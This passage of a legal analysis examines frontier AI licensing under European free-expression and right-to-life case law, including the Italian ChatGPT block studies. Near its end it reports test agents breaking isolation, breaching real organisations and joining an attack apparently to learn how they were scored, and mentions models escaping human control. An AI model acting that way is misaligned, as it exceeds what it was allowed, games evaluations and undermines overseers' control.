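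European judges would probably take a similar position. They could treat publishing code as expression and consider the code's function when deciding whether the restriction is justified. Article 10 allows restrictions for public safety and the prevention of crime, so a court need not exclude dangerous code from the article's scope.

### Model weights

Model weights are harder to classify as expression, partly because nobody can get an idea from reading several hundred billion numbers. According to Wolters Kluwer's copyright article *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, weights are also numerical values rather than text in a programming language, and no programmer controls them.

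Freedom of expression can protect information even when it conveys no message from an author. In *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi v Finland* (2017), a company had published the tax data of 1.2 million people. The Strasbourg court accepted that stopping it from publishing data in bulk interfered with its freedom of expression, although it upheld the ban to protect privacy. The raw figures counted as information, and a court could say the same of model weights, at least where researchers release them so that others can check a paper.

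Judges also disagree about what weights contain. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not a copy of the photographs used in training. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics. These were first-instance copyright judgments about different models, but if weights can contain a lyric, it is harder to argue that they contain no expression.

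A developer can also argue that Article 10 covers weights as a means of communication. In *Autronic v Switzerland* (1990), about a company that wanted to receive Soviet television by satellite dish, the Strasbourg court held that Article 10 protects the means of transmission and reception as well as the content. The court applied the article to the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay in *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v Sweden* (2013) because the site's operators gave others the means to exchange information. In *Engels v Russia* (2020), about a web page on tools for getting around internet filters, it compared suppressing such information to restricting printers and photocopiers because someone might use them to copy extremist material.

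Unlike a photocopier, a frontier model may be dangerous because of what it adds to its user's knowledge, for example by helping to design a weapon. The operators of The Pirate Bay also lost their case, in which the court gave Sweden a wide margin of appreciation and accepted their prison sentences. A court would therefore probably accept that the publication limit interferes with expression when it stops someone from releasing model weights, but it might treat the interference as less serious than a ban on an article or a book.

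### Outputs

A journalist gives a model her notes, asks for an article in English, corrects the result and publishes it. The article is her expression, just as it would be if she had hired a translator. The connection to a human speaker is much weaker when a software agent posts 10,000 product reviews that no one has read.

The Council of Europe proposes four criteria for the cases in between: the degree of human agency, the design choices behind the system, the substance of what the person conveys, and how closely the output reflects what the person intended. These criteria fit a dispute about a particular text or picture, but they are less useful for a licensing requirement, which holds back the whole model before anyone has produced anything with it.

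A developer might claim the outputs as its own expression, since it trained the model to answer in a certain tone and to refuse certain requests. This claim is weak, because the developer does not know what the model will produce for each user. The developer has a stronger case if it argues that it wants to make the model available, and treats the outputs as something that users would create or receive.

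### What developers and users lose

Freedom of expression belongs to audiences as well as speakers. Lopes and Ashok, in the Rivista di diritti comparati (2026), call it "double-sided". Refusing a licence stops a developer from imparting something and its users from receiving it, and courts may assess these losses differently.

The user's right to receive information depends on a willing provider. The Strasbourg court held in *Leander v Sweden* (1987) that a state may not prevent a person from receiving information that others wish to impart. European users can argue that an authority interfered with this right if it refuses permission for a model that a company wants to offer, but they have no complaint against a public authority if the company keeps the model out of Europe for commercial reasons.

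The seriousness of that interference depends on the alternatives available. In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v Sweden* (2008), a family of Iraqi origin lost their rented flat because they would not take down a satellite dish. The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10 because the family had no other way to watch television in Arabic and Farsi at the time. It counted cultural programmes and entertainment as part of their loss. A user who can switch to a slightly older model loses much less than this family did, but a blind user who relies on the only model that describes images accurately in Maltese might lose as much.

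A user's loss can also carry more legal weight than the developer's. A company that sells access to a model has mainly commercial interests, while a customer may be using it to write an election leaflet or search thousands of pages of public contracts for signs of corruption. A court that considered only the applicant's sales would underestimate the burden on expression.

### The licensing sentence in Article 10

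The last sentence of Article 10(1) seems to help legislators because it allows states to require "the licensing of broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". The drafters added it because radio frequencies were scarce and most European states ran broadcasting as a monopoly.

Groppera Radio broadcast from an Italian mountain to listeners in Switzerland, and the Swiss authorities forbade cable companies to relay its programmes. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban. But it held that the sentence on licensing in Article 10 mainly allows states to control how broadcasting is organised, particularly its technical side, and that licensing measures must still meet the conditions in the article's second paragraph. Like any other restriction on expression, a licensing system must therefore be necessary in a democratic society.

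In *Informationsverein Lentia v Austria* (1993), five applicants wanted to run private radio or television stations, but Austria allowed only its public broadcaster to operate. The court accepted that the licensing sentence in Article 10(1) lets a state grant or refuse a licence for reasons that Article 10(2) does not list, such as the quality and balance of programmes or the needs of a local audience. It still found a violation, because a public monopoly restricts expression more than any other way of securing those aims, and technical progress meant that a shortage of frequencies could no longer justify it.

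In *Demuth v Switzerland* (2002), the Strasbourg court sided with the Swiss government, which had refused Walter Demuth a licence for Car TV, a planned cable channel devoted entirely to cars. The court found that the Swiss licensing system could contribute to the quality and balance of programmes, and that review may be less severe where the speech is commercial. In his dissent, Judge Jörundsson (2002) pointed out that the channel would also have covered road safety, traffic policy and the environment, which are matters of public interest, and he thought this narrowed the state's discretion. He also rejected the government's suggestion that Demuth could get a licence by adding cultural or political programmes, because a channel about cars could not do so and keep its purpose.

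A legislator would gain little by relying on this sentence for frontier models. It lists broadcasting, television and cinema, and a company that answers individual requests on its servers is not obviously in any of these industries. The legislator could reply that courts read the Convention in light of present-day conditions, so "broadcasting" may cover newer services. But this reading would widen an exception to a right, and scarcity, the original reason for the exception, does not apply to software that anyone can copy.

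Even if a court accepted the argument, the licence would still have to be necessary. The licensing sentence would only widen the list of permitted aims, and a safety licence does not need that, because national security, public safety and the prevention of crime are already listed. A legislator would need the sentence only to refuse models for reasons like those in Demuth's case, such as shallow or politically unbalanced answers. An authority that judged models on such grounds would be controlling content, and Jörundsson's objection would then be strong, because people discuss every subject of public interest with general-purpose models.

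### Permission before publication

A prior restraint blocks expression before publication instead of penalising it afterwards. The leading case is *Observer and Guardian v United Kingdom* (1991). Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, had written a memoir called *Spycatcher*, and the English courts forbade two newspapers to report his allegations while the government tried to suppress the book. The Strasbourg court held that Article 10 does not rule out prior restraints, but that their dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny". It explained that even a short delay may take away the value of news.

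The court narrowly accepted the ban for the first year, while the material was still confidential. It unanimously found that the ban was a violation from the end of July 1987, because the book had by then appeared in the United States and the material was no longer secret.

The publication limit could run into the same problem. If a developer outside Europe has already released equivalent weights, a European group that must keep its own unpublished can argue that the limit no longer achieves anything. This argument is strong for a training method, which anyone can use once they have read it. It is weaker for weights if the authority can show that further copies would give many more people the ability. The authority would need evidence of this, and could not assume that a restriction that was useful six months ago is still useful.

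Europe has precedents for requiring permission before someone distributes a work. British law required a certificate for each video recording before anyone could supply it, and the authorities refused one to an 18-minute film about the visions of Saint Teresa because they considered it blasphemous. In *Wingrove v United Kingdom* (1996), the Strasbourg court upheld the refusal, while stressing that prior restraint calls for special scrutiny. A system of advance permission can therefore survive review, but the judgment relied on the wide discretion that states have in matters of morals and religion, so a safety authority would have to rely on its evidence of danger instead.

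The grounds for refusal must also be clear. In *Gawęda v Poland* (2002), Polish courts refused to register a man's two periodicals because they thought the titles conflicted with reality. The Strasbourg court found a violation because an applicant could not have foreseen such a reason from the registration rules. A list of restricted AI methods that ended with "and any other method of comparable concern" would invite the same objection. Hertel's case and the dispute over the H5N1 manuscript show what is at stake for scientists, but the protection against prior restraint also covers a hobbyist who has never written a paper.

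### When a restriction also affects lawful users

Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student in Turkey, kept his academic work on a website built with Google Sites. In 2009 a Turkish court ordered a block on someone else's site on the same service because it considered that site insulting to Atatürk. The telecommunications authority said it could only block that site by blocking all of Google Sites, and Yıldırım lost access to his own. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012), the Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10. Turkish law did not authorise a block on the whole service, and the Turkish courts had not considered how much lawful information it would make inaccessible.

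*Cengiz* followed the same reasoning. Turkey had blocked YouTube for more than two years because of ten videos, although the law did not allow it to block an entire site over the content of some pages. The court also recognised that YouTube let citizens publish and find political information that traditional media ignored.

A capability limit could have a similar effect. Suppose a model can help plan an attack on a power grid and can also translate court documents, explain tax law and write software. Banning it would deny a few potential attackers that help, but would also deprive millions of people of the model's other uses. The legislator would have to consider this loss openly, which the Turkish authorities did not do.

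The comparison is imperfect in two respects. First, a regulation that clearly forbade such models would provide the legal basis that was missing in Turkey. Second, a website operator can remove one page without affecting the others, while a model's dangerous and useful abilities depend on the same weights. If nobody can reliably separate them, the legislator has a better reason for a broad restriction than Turkey had. But a ban on the whole model looks excessive if the provider can block the dangerous requests on its own servers.

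Filters can also restrict freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland challenged an EU copyright rule that in practice makes large platforms check uploads before anyone can see them. The Court of Justice agreed that this limited the freedom in Article 11, but upheld the rule because it came with safeguards for lawful content. It said that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would be incompatible with that freedom. The Council of Europe similarly warns that badly designed filters in AI tools may, in the worst case, amount to censorship. A law that pushed developers to refuse every question about electricity networks would thus burden engineering students and journalists even if no licence were ever refused.

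### How much the content matters

The Strasbourg court leaves states very little room to restrict political speech and debate on matters of public interest, but more room to restrict commercial speech, as in *Demuth*. The Court of Justice follows a similar pattern. In *Neptune Distribution* (2015), it accepted that Article 11 covers what a company prints on its mineral water bottles, but upheld EU rules that stopped the company from advertising its water as low in salt.

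An advertisement for a new model is commercial speech, while a report about its failures is political or scientific speech. The model itself fits none of these categories because it can serve almost any purpose. It is too simple to describe it as an instrument of democratic debate, as a developer would, or as a product that people mostly use at work, as the legislator would. A court would do better to ask which uses the measure prevents and whether other models can serve them.

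The reason for the restriction also matters. If an authority refused to license a model because it gave extreme political opinions, a court would be highly suspicious, because the authority would be restricting ideas. A refusal based on tests of the model's ability to attack power grids is unrelated to anyone's opinions, so any loss of political speech is a side effect. The state must still justify that loss, but the refusal does not suggest that it wants to control debate.

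A general rule can sometimes be justified even when it restricts political speech. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), an animal protection group wanted to advertise on television, where British law banned all political advertising. The Strasbourg court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. It gave weight to the fact that Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban thoroughly, and that the group could still use other media. It also accepted that a general rule may be justified despite hard individual cases if deciding each case separately would be unworkable or open to abuse.

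This reasoning would help defend a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations against a developer who says its own model is harmless. But the narrow vote shows how controversial such rules are. The group could also still publish its message on the internet, whereas a limit on publishing weights applies to every medium.

### Art and the tools of artists

Artists can rely on Article 13 of the Charter as well as on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Strasbourg court applied to art in *Müller v Switzerland* (1988). Josef Felix Müller had painted three crudely detailed pictures of sexual acts for an exhibition in Fribourg. The Swiss courts fined him and the organisers for obscenity and confiscated the paintings, which he got back in 1988. The Strasbourg court recognised that people who create or exhibit art contribute to the exchange of ideas, but found no violation because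 states have wide discretion in protecting morals.

The case protects artists but does not privilege them over other speakers. It also concerned finished works, while a frontier licence affects the means of making them. *Pelham* (2019) is more useful on that point. Two German music producers had taken about two seconds of rhythm from a Kraftwerk recording and repeated it in a new song. The Court of Justice described sampling as a form of artistic expression that Article 13 protects. Sampling depends on an electronic sampler, so Article 13 probably also protects making pictures or music with an AI model, but that protection does not give artists a right to the newest model.

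The effect on artists depends on how broad the restriction is. A narrow capability limit would barely affect a novelist who wants to describe a blackout in Milan, because a working plan of attack would not make her story more convincing. A ban on the general-purpose model would affect every stage of a film-maker's work, such as drafting dialogue, sketching scenes, composing music and translating subtitles. He could still make the film with older models or without AI, but perhaps not on the same budget. The Council of Europe counts lower barriers to creative work among the benefits of generative AI.

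A narrow limit can become broad in practice if developers comply by making their models refuse anything about poison, explosives or hacking. Crime writers and satirists will then meet refusals that the law never required. The Council of Europe mentions artistic expression, parody and satire as areas where automated moderation goes wrong because it misses the context. A legislator can reduce this risk by defining the restricted ability as practical help for an attack, so that the law does not restrict the subject itself.

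How much art gains from these tools is also disputed. The Council of Europe cites research in which people who used AI to invent products had better individual ideas, but the group's ideas became 41% less diverse. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that delaying a model would impoverish European culture. It does not justify a restriction, since neither Article 10 nor Article 13 protects only original work.

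EU legislators have already made allowances for art in the AI Act. The original proposal exempted deepfakes from its labelling rule where they were necessary for freedom of expression or the arts, subject to safeguards for other people (Ó Fathaigh, 2021, *European Commission*). The final Act is stricter, because artists must disclose that such content is artificial, but they may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This kind of allowance works for a labelling rule, but it would work badly for licensing, because a dangerous model remains dangerous when an artist owns it.

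### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy is a rare case of a European authority cutting off a widely used AI model. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority acted against OpenAI over the company's use of personal data, and OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns.

Economists used the block as a natural experiment. They compared public activity records from GitHub, a code-sharing platform, for programmers in Italy and in countries where ChatGPT still worked. If activity in the two groups had moved in parallel before the block, a difference that appeared afterwards could be its effect.

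*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released within three weeks of the block, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure counts only software releases (finished versions that others can download) by users who listed an organisation on their profile. On an average day, 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block lowered that share by about 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, nor did the activity of users without a listed organisation.

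A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper. It covers more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the block and the four after it, and finds no significant effect on overall output. Users with newer accounts, whom the paper treats as less experienced, became slightly more productive. The share of them who produced something on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from about 23%, a weakly significant increase, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. The paper suggests that beginners may have lost time on ChatGPT's mistakes, but it cannot rule out that the tool simply distracted them.

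In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 users for 16 weeks and found that output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the block. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Italian developers also took up fewer new programming languages, although that estimate is only weakly significant.

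| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Main period after the block began | 2 working days | 4 working days | 4 weeks of the block and 4 weeks after it |
| Overall result | Fewer releases by users with an organisation | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% during the block |
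| Less experienced users | Drop in releases mainly among older accounts | Slightly more output | Output down 15.2% |

The longer period does not fully explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues also estimated the effect week by week and found output already down by about 8% in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined. The studies differ in their comparison countries, how they define a beginner, and what they count. One records how much each person did, while the other mainly records whether a person did anything that day. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, but the launch dates given by Bonabi and colleagues show that neither had reached Europe.

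Many Italians also got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in Google searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and in use of the anonymity network Tor. The true effect of losing ChatGPT may therefore have been larger than the measured one. A block that users can easily avoid also protects less, which matters for suitability.

None of these figures measures expression directly. Programmers' output on GitHub is mainly evidence about productivity, even if some of the code is expression. A study of financial analysts comes closer, because analysts publish their forecasts. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Restricting an AI tool can therefore reduce the information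 that reaches people who never use it.

The block is also an uncertain guide to the effects of a licence today. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few people had reorganised their work around it, and a similar block would probably cause more disruption now. The market licence, however, would delay models that nobody in Europe had begun to use and would leave older ones in place. The Italian evidence is more relevant to the withdrawal of a model already on the market. The 2024 result does not give a legislator proof that such a withdrawal is harmless, but a challenger should not cite the 50% figure, because its authors have replaced it.

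### How the four measures restrict expression

The market licence would burden expression only lightly if a decision came within about six weeks and the model ran on the provider's servers. The provider's interest is largely commercial, and users would keep the models they already had. A refusal would be more serious, especially for people who could show, as the academics in *Cengiz* did, that nothing else met their needs. Review would be stricter if the licence stopped a developer from offering a model for download, because it would then act as a prior restraint on publishing the weights.

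The training licence affects expression least, because before training ends there is no model to share and no output to read. The developer would have to argue that the state is restricting a means of future communication. A court might accept that argument for a run that could serve no purpose other than communication, such as training a public model for a minority language. For most runs, the loss fits better under the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of scientific research.

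The capability limit is a heavier burden on users because it has no end date. In *RT France v Council* (2022), the General Court upheld the EU's ban on broadcasts by a Russian state-funded channel. It found that the ban respected the essence of free expression, partly because it was temporary and reversible. A permanent limit could not be defended on that ground, though it would also leave people free to express any opinion with any other model. The outcome would depend on whether developers could remove the dangerous ability and keep the rest. If they could, the limit would have little effect on speakers and artists. Otherwise, it would amount to a ban on the best general-purpose models, and the legislator would have to justify the loss of all their lawful uses.

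Of the four restrictions, the publication limit is the most open to challenge under Article 10, because it binds individuals as well as companies, applies before publication, and covers written methods that are expression on any view. To justify restricting weights, the legislator can argue that they are functional and cannot be recalled once published. To restrict a method described in words, it would have to show that the particular description would give attackers practical help and that the same information was not already in circulation. An engineer who wants to publish an article criticising the list of restricted methods should not need permission unless the article contains the withheld details.

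## How much legal weight preventing catastrophe carries

No European treaty lists "preventing catastrophe" among the reasons for restricting a right, so a legislator has to frame it as an aim that courts already recognise. Public security and health count as objectives of general interest under the Charter, and the Convention accepts similar aims. In *Tsakouridis* (2010), an expulsion case, the Court of Justice treated threats to essential public services and to "the survival of the population" as matters of public security. An attack on the power grid or an engineered epidemic would easily qualify as such a threat.

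A restriction's aim also affects how severe it may be. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned laws that made telecoms companies keep data about all their customers. The Court held that protecting national security can justify more serious interferences than fighting crime, but only while the state faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The EU legislature could not simply invoke national security, because the treaties leave it to the member states. The legislature would have to cite public security and health, and a court would probably still want solid grounds for believing the threat exists.

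Protecting life carries the most weight. Article 2 of the Charter and Article 2 of the Convention both guarantee the right to life, with the same meaning.

### When the state must act

The state is allowed to act for an ordinary aim, but if the aim is to protect a right, it may also have a duty to act, which lawyers call a positive obligation. There are then rights on both sides, so a developer cannot present the dispute as its own fundamental rights against a mere policy preference. A government that does nothing may also have to defend its inaction in court.

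The duty to protect life does not suspend anyone else's rights. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg court stressed that the police must respect the legal limits on their powers even when they are protecting life. A licence that served the right to life would therefore still have to be necessary and proportionate. The duty also gives the EU no new power to legislate, because Article 51(2) of the Charter rules that out. It falls mainly on the member states, but the EU can cite it to support a law it already has the power to adopt.

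Almost any safety rule, including speed limits and food hygiene rules, protects somebody's life. If that were enough, the right to life would add weight to almost every safety restriction. The Strasbourg court therefore requires a certain level of risk before the state has a duty to protect life, and how much certainty it requires varies between cases.

### A known danger at a rubbish tip

The European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a rubbish tip in the Istanbul district of Ümraniye. Local councils had dumped household waste there since the early 1970s, and a slum had grown up around the tip. In May 1991, court-appointed experts warned that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion and that homes stood 50 metres from the waste. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the local authorities to fix the problem. The city council resisted, and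 later opposed an attempt to close the tip. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded and the waste buried the houses below. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız.

The court held that the duty to protect life applies to any activity, public or private, that may endanger life, and especially to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. States need rules suited to the activity and its level of risk, and these rules "must govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity".

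A government defending a frontier licence would quote that passage. The passage supports treating licensing as a normal way to protect life, but it does not oblige states to license every dangerous activity. The court also required practical safety measures, information for the public and procedures for finding mistakes. It found Turkey responsible because the tip had operated in breach of technical standards and without coherent supervision. A developer could reply that the AI Act already provides for evaluation, incident reports and supervision.

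The risk in Ümraniye was almost certain to materialise. The authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular residents. The court accepted that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, but a gas-extraction system was well within their means.

AI lacks most of the features that made the case easy. An authority may know which company runs a frontier model, but it cannot say who would die, when, or by what chain of events. And while nobody disputed that methane can explode, experts disagree about whether some of the proposed chains of events are possible.

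### Climate change and victims everywhere

Climate change resembles AI more closely because it endangers whole populations. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four women and an association of more than 2,000 women with an average age of 73 complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They cited evidence that heatwaves increase deaths among older women in particular.

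The court rejected the four individual complaints because the women had not shown a pressing need for individual protection. It allowed the association to sue on its members' behalf and found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, the right to private and family life. Switzerland had no emissions targets in force for 2025 to 2030 and had not quantified how much it could still emit. The court left open whether the right to life also applied. It said that right would apply only if the threat to life was serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and the harm was somewhat close in time.

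The judgment strengthens a government's position. The court held that climate protection should carry "considerable weight" against competing considerations because the harm is severe and may be irreversible. States have little discretion over whether to pursue this aim, but a wide choice of means, and they can act before they have complete data. The court also quoted its statement in an earlier case that property should not take priority over environmental protection.

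Switzerland argued that one small country could hardly change the climate. The court replied that a state is responsible if reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". The EU legislature would face a similar objection, since most frontier developers train their models elsewhere. It could give a similar answer if its measures had a real effect.

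But the court based the weight it gave to climate protection on more than the size of the danger. It also relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which no government in the case disputed, and on treaties in which states had already committed to limiting the rise in temperature. There is no comparable consensus or treaty on AI. In November 2026, the European Parliament called for an international agreement, which confirms that none existed at the time.

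Frontier AI is closer to the rubbish tip than to the climate in one respect, because a small number of laboratories train frontier models and an authority can inspect those laboratories, whereas greenhouse gases come from farms, homes and cars. This makes a licence easier to apply, but it is not evidence that the models are dangerous.

### Toxic waste with uncertain effects

In *Cannavacciuolo v Italy*, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Italy had violated the right to life through its prolonged inaction on waste dumping in the Terra dei Fuochi, an area of Campania in southern Italy where some 2.9 million people live. People dumped, buried and burned waste on private land there, often on behalf of organised crime. The Court's press release, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025), mentions higher cancer rates and polluted groundwater in the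 area.

Residents could not prove exactly what the waste had done to their health. According to the registry's summary of the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), this uncertainty did not remove Italy's duty to protect them, because the risk itself was sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent. Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers, describes this as a precautionary approach. Another group, in Francis Taylor Building's *Putting Out Fires* (2025), calls the judgment the first to find a violation of Article 2 over environmental pollution. (The deaths in Ümraniye resulted from an explosion.)

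The case helps a government justify restrictions aimed at misuse, because the state was responsible for failing to respond even though most of the immediate wrongdoers were private criminals. It helps less when the causes of harm are disputed. Toxic waste was demonstrably present in Campania, and the uncertainty concerned its effects on particular people. With AI, the uncertainty often arises earlier in the chain of causes. Scientists know that an engineered virus could kill millions, but they disagree about how much a model would help someone make one. They also disagree about whether a model escaping human control could lead to mass deaths.

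The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025) gave Italy two years to put in place a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. A government that relied on the right to life could therefore meet its duty under that right through supervision and openness, without requiring anyone to obtain permission.

The court also refused to let associations sue on the residents' behalf, because it limited the rule from the Swiss case to climate change. An AI safety charity would probably fail for the same reason if it asked the court to make a state license frontier AI. The duty to protect life is therefore more useful to a government defending a frontier AI licensing law than to campaigners seeking one.

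The court has, however, accepted a duty towards victims whom nobody could have identified in advance. *Kotilainen v Finland* (2020) concerned a student who shot ten people dead at a college in Kauhajoki in 2008. The police had interviewed him the day before about videos he had posted, but let him keep his licensed pistol. They had no reason to know of an immediate risk to particular people, so the stricter duty from *Osman* did not apply. The court still found a violation, because firearms are so dangerous that the police should have taken the pistol as a precaution. It noted that this would not have interfered significantly with anyone's competing rights. The case differs from frontier licensing in that licensing would interfere significantly with such rights, and the police had specific warning signs about one man.

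### Kalkar and the risk that remains

In 1978, the German Federal Constitutional Court considered how much uncertainty a state may accept when it licenses a dangerous technology. The authorities had issued a first partial permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. A fast breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Josef Maas, a farmer living next to the site, sued, and an administrative court asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act could cover such a reactor without a new decision by parliament.

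The Act allowed a permit only if the operator had taken the precautions that the state of science and technology required. The Constitutional Court upheld it. The court held that a nuclear accident would be so grave that even a remote probability of one triggered the state's duty to protect life. But parliament did not have to exclude every risk. The court reasoned that demanding absolute certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost all licensing of technology. The state had to ensure that damage was practically impossible by the standards of "practical reason", and everyone had to bear the uncertainty that remained.

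Lawyers call this remainder the residual risk. Legislators can cite Kalkar to support acting on a low probability of enormous harm. The decision is also an argument against the claim that the right to life forbids any model that might conceivably cause a disaster. It is less useful to developers, because it concerned the risk that citizens must tolerate once parliament has permitted a technology. It did not oblige parliament to permit everything below that level, and the same court later accepted a precautionary law, without proof of danger, in its 2010 judgment on genetic engineering.

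The court also let the authority refuse a permit to an applicant who had met every condition, because of the special nature of nuclear power. It would be unwise to copy this in an EU frontier law after *AGET Iraklis*, where a law failed because its grounds for refusal were vague. It would be easier to adopt the court's view that the legislature may have to reconsider its choice if new developments undermine the basis for it. A frontier law should therefore include a review date.

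Nuclear engineers in 1978 could trace many failures through pumps, valves and cooling circuits, but AI developers have no equally developed way to show that a dangerous outcome is practically impossible. A legislature that applied the Kalkar standard strictly might have to refuse every frontier model, including some that are harmless. If it chose a looser standard, it would have to specify what risk is acceptable.

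The AI Act does not settle how much legal weight preventing catastrophe carries. Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the Act gives no numerical threshold for harms to rights such as privacy and equality. He compares the duty with the principle in safety regulation that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. For dangers involving thousands of deaths, that principle leaves a great deal of discretion to whoever decides what is practicable.

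### Size, probability and the effect of the measure

People who argue for restrictions often point to how terrible a catastrophe would be, as if that justified the particular measure. A court needs to know the size of the harm, its probability, and how much the measure would lower that probability. Multiplied together, these give the number of deaths that the measure can be expected to prevent:

expected deaths prevented per year = deaths in a catastrophe × yearly probability × share of that probability removed

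Suppose that a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and has a probability of 1 in 10,000 each year. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. A licence that removed 30% of the probability would prevent 300 of them, and one that removed 1% would prevent 10. The catastrophe is equally terrible in both cases, but the second licence does much less good. (All these figures are invented.)

Each number needs its own evidence. Past epidemics can help establish the size of the harm, while incidents, tests and forecasts are relevant to its probability. A government has to show the effect of the licence by explaining which route to disaster it blocks and how often the AI Act would have left that route open. The four measures in the running example block different routes, so each needs a separate estimate.

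The case law also deals with these numbers separately. Under Kalkar, a very large harm can make up for a low probability, but not for an ineffective measure. The "real prospect" standard from the Swiss case does concern effectiveness, but it determines when a state is responsible for doing too little. A developer whose rights the state has restricted can demand more, such as proof that a milder measure would not work equally well.

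Multiplying probability by harm becomes misleading when the numbers are extreme. If the harm is the death of all eight billion people, a probability of one in a million a year means 8,000 expected deaths a year. Almost any restriction would look small by comparison, and anyone could invent a danger of that kind. The legal requirement of a genuine and ascertainable threat guards against this, because the government has to produce evidence for the danger before its size can count.

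### What a government could file in late 2026

Judges usually accept a legislature's forecast if solid evidence supports it. The broadest evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They reported that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also found that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant areas. The report is AI's closest equivalent to the climate panel's work, although it appeared in February, before the summer's incidents.

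METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July breach of Hugging Face. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scoring them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

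Developers have also published findings about their own models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A court might consider such findings more credible because they invite regulation, but it should also consider that companies set these thresholds themselves and may benefit from making a product sound powerful.

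| Evidence | Ordinary serious harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI can assist crimes such as hacking | There are plausible routes to mass deaths, but no agreed probability |
| Breaches during tests | Agents can break into real companies' systems | Isolation can fail for many agents at once; there is no evidence that deaths would follow |
| OpenAI's "Critical" finding | The model could make severe cyberattacks easier | An attack on infrastructure becomes more plausible; the finding does not show how likely anyone is to try |
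| Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5 | The model could help capable attackers | The company did not find the ability it associates with novel weapons of mass destruction |

This evidence would strongly support treating AI-assisted hacking as a present danger. The evidence on mass deaths is much weaker, since it consists of abilities, near misses and expert judgment. A government that wants the extra legal weight given to preventing catastrophe should therefore set out the missing steps, such as how an attacker would get from a model's advice to a working weapon, and say which steps tests have confirmed.

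A challenger would focus on the probability of catastrophe. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed after months of exchanging arguments. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

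These forecasts predate the models of 2026 and are opinions about an event that has never happened, so a challenger can fairly argue that they do not measure anything. But they do not show that the risk is negligible either. Even 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly, which is not obviously below what the court in Kalkar called a remote probability. The wide range mainly affects how a legislator should defend a law. If the law would still make sense at 0.38%, the reviewing court doesn't have to choose between the experts, as it would if the law were justified only at 10%.

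### Lives lost through delay

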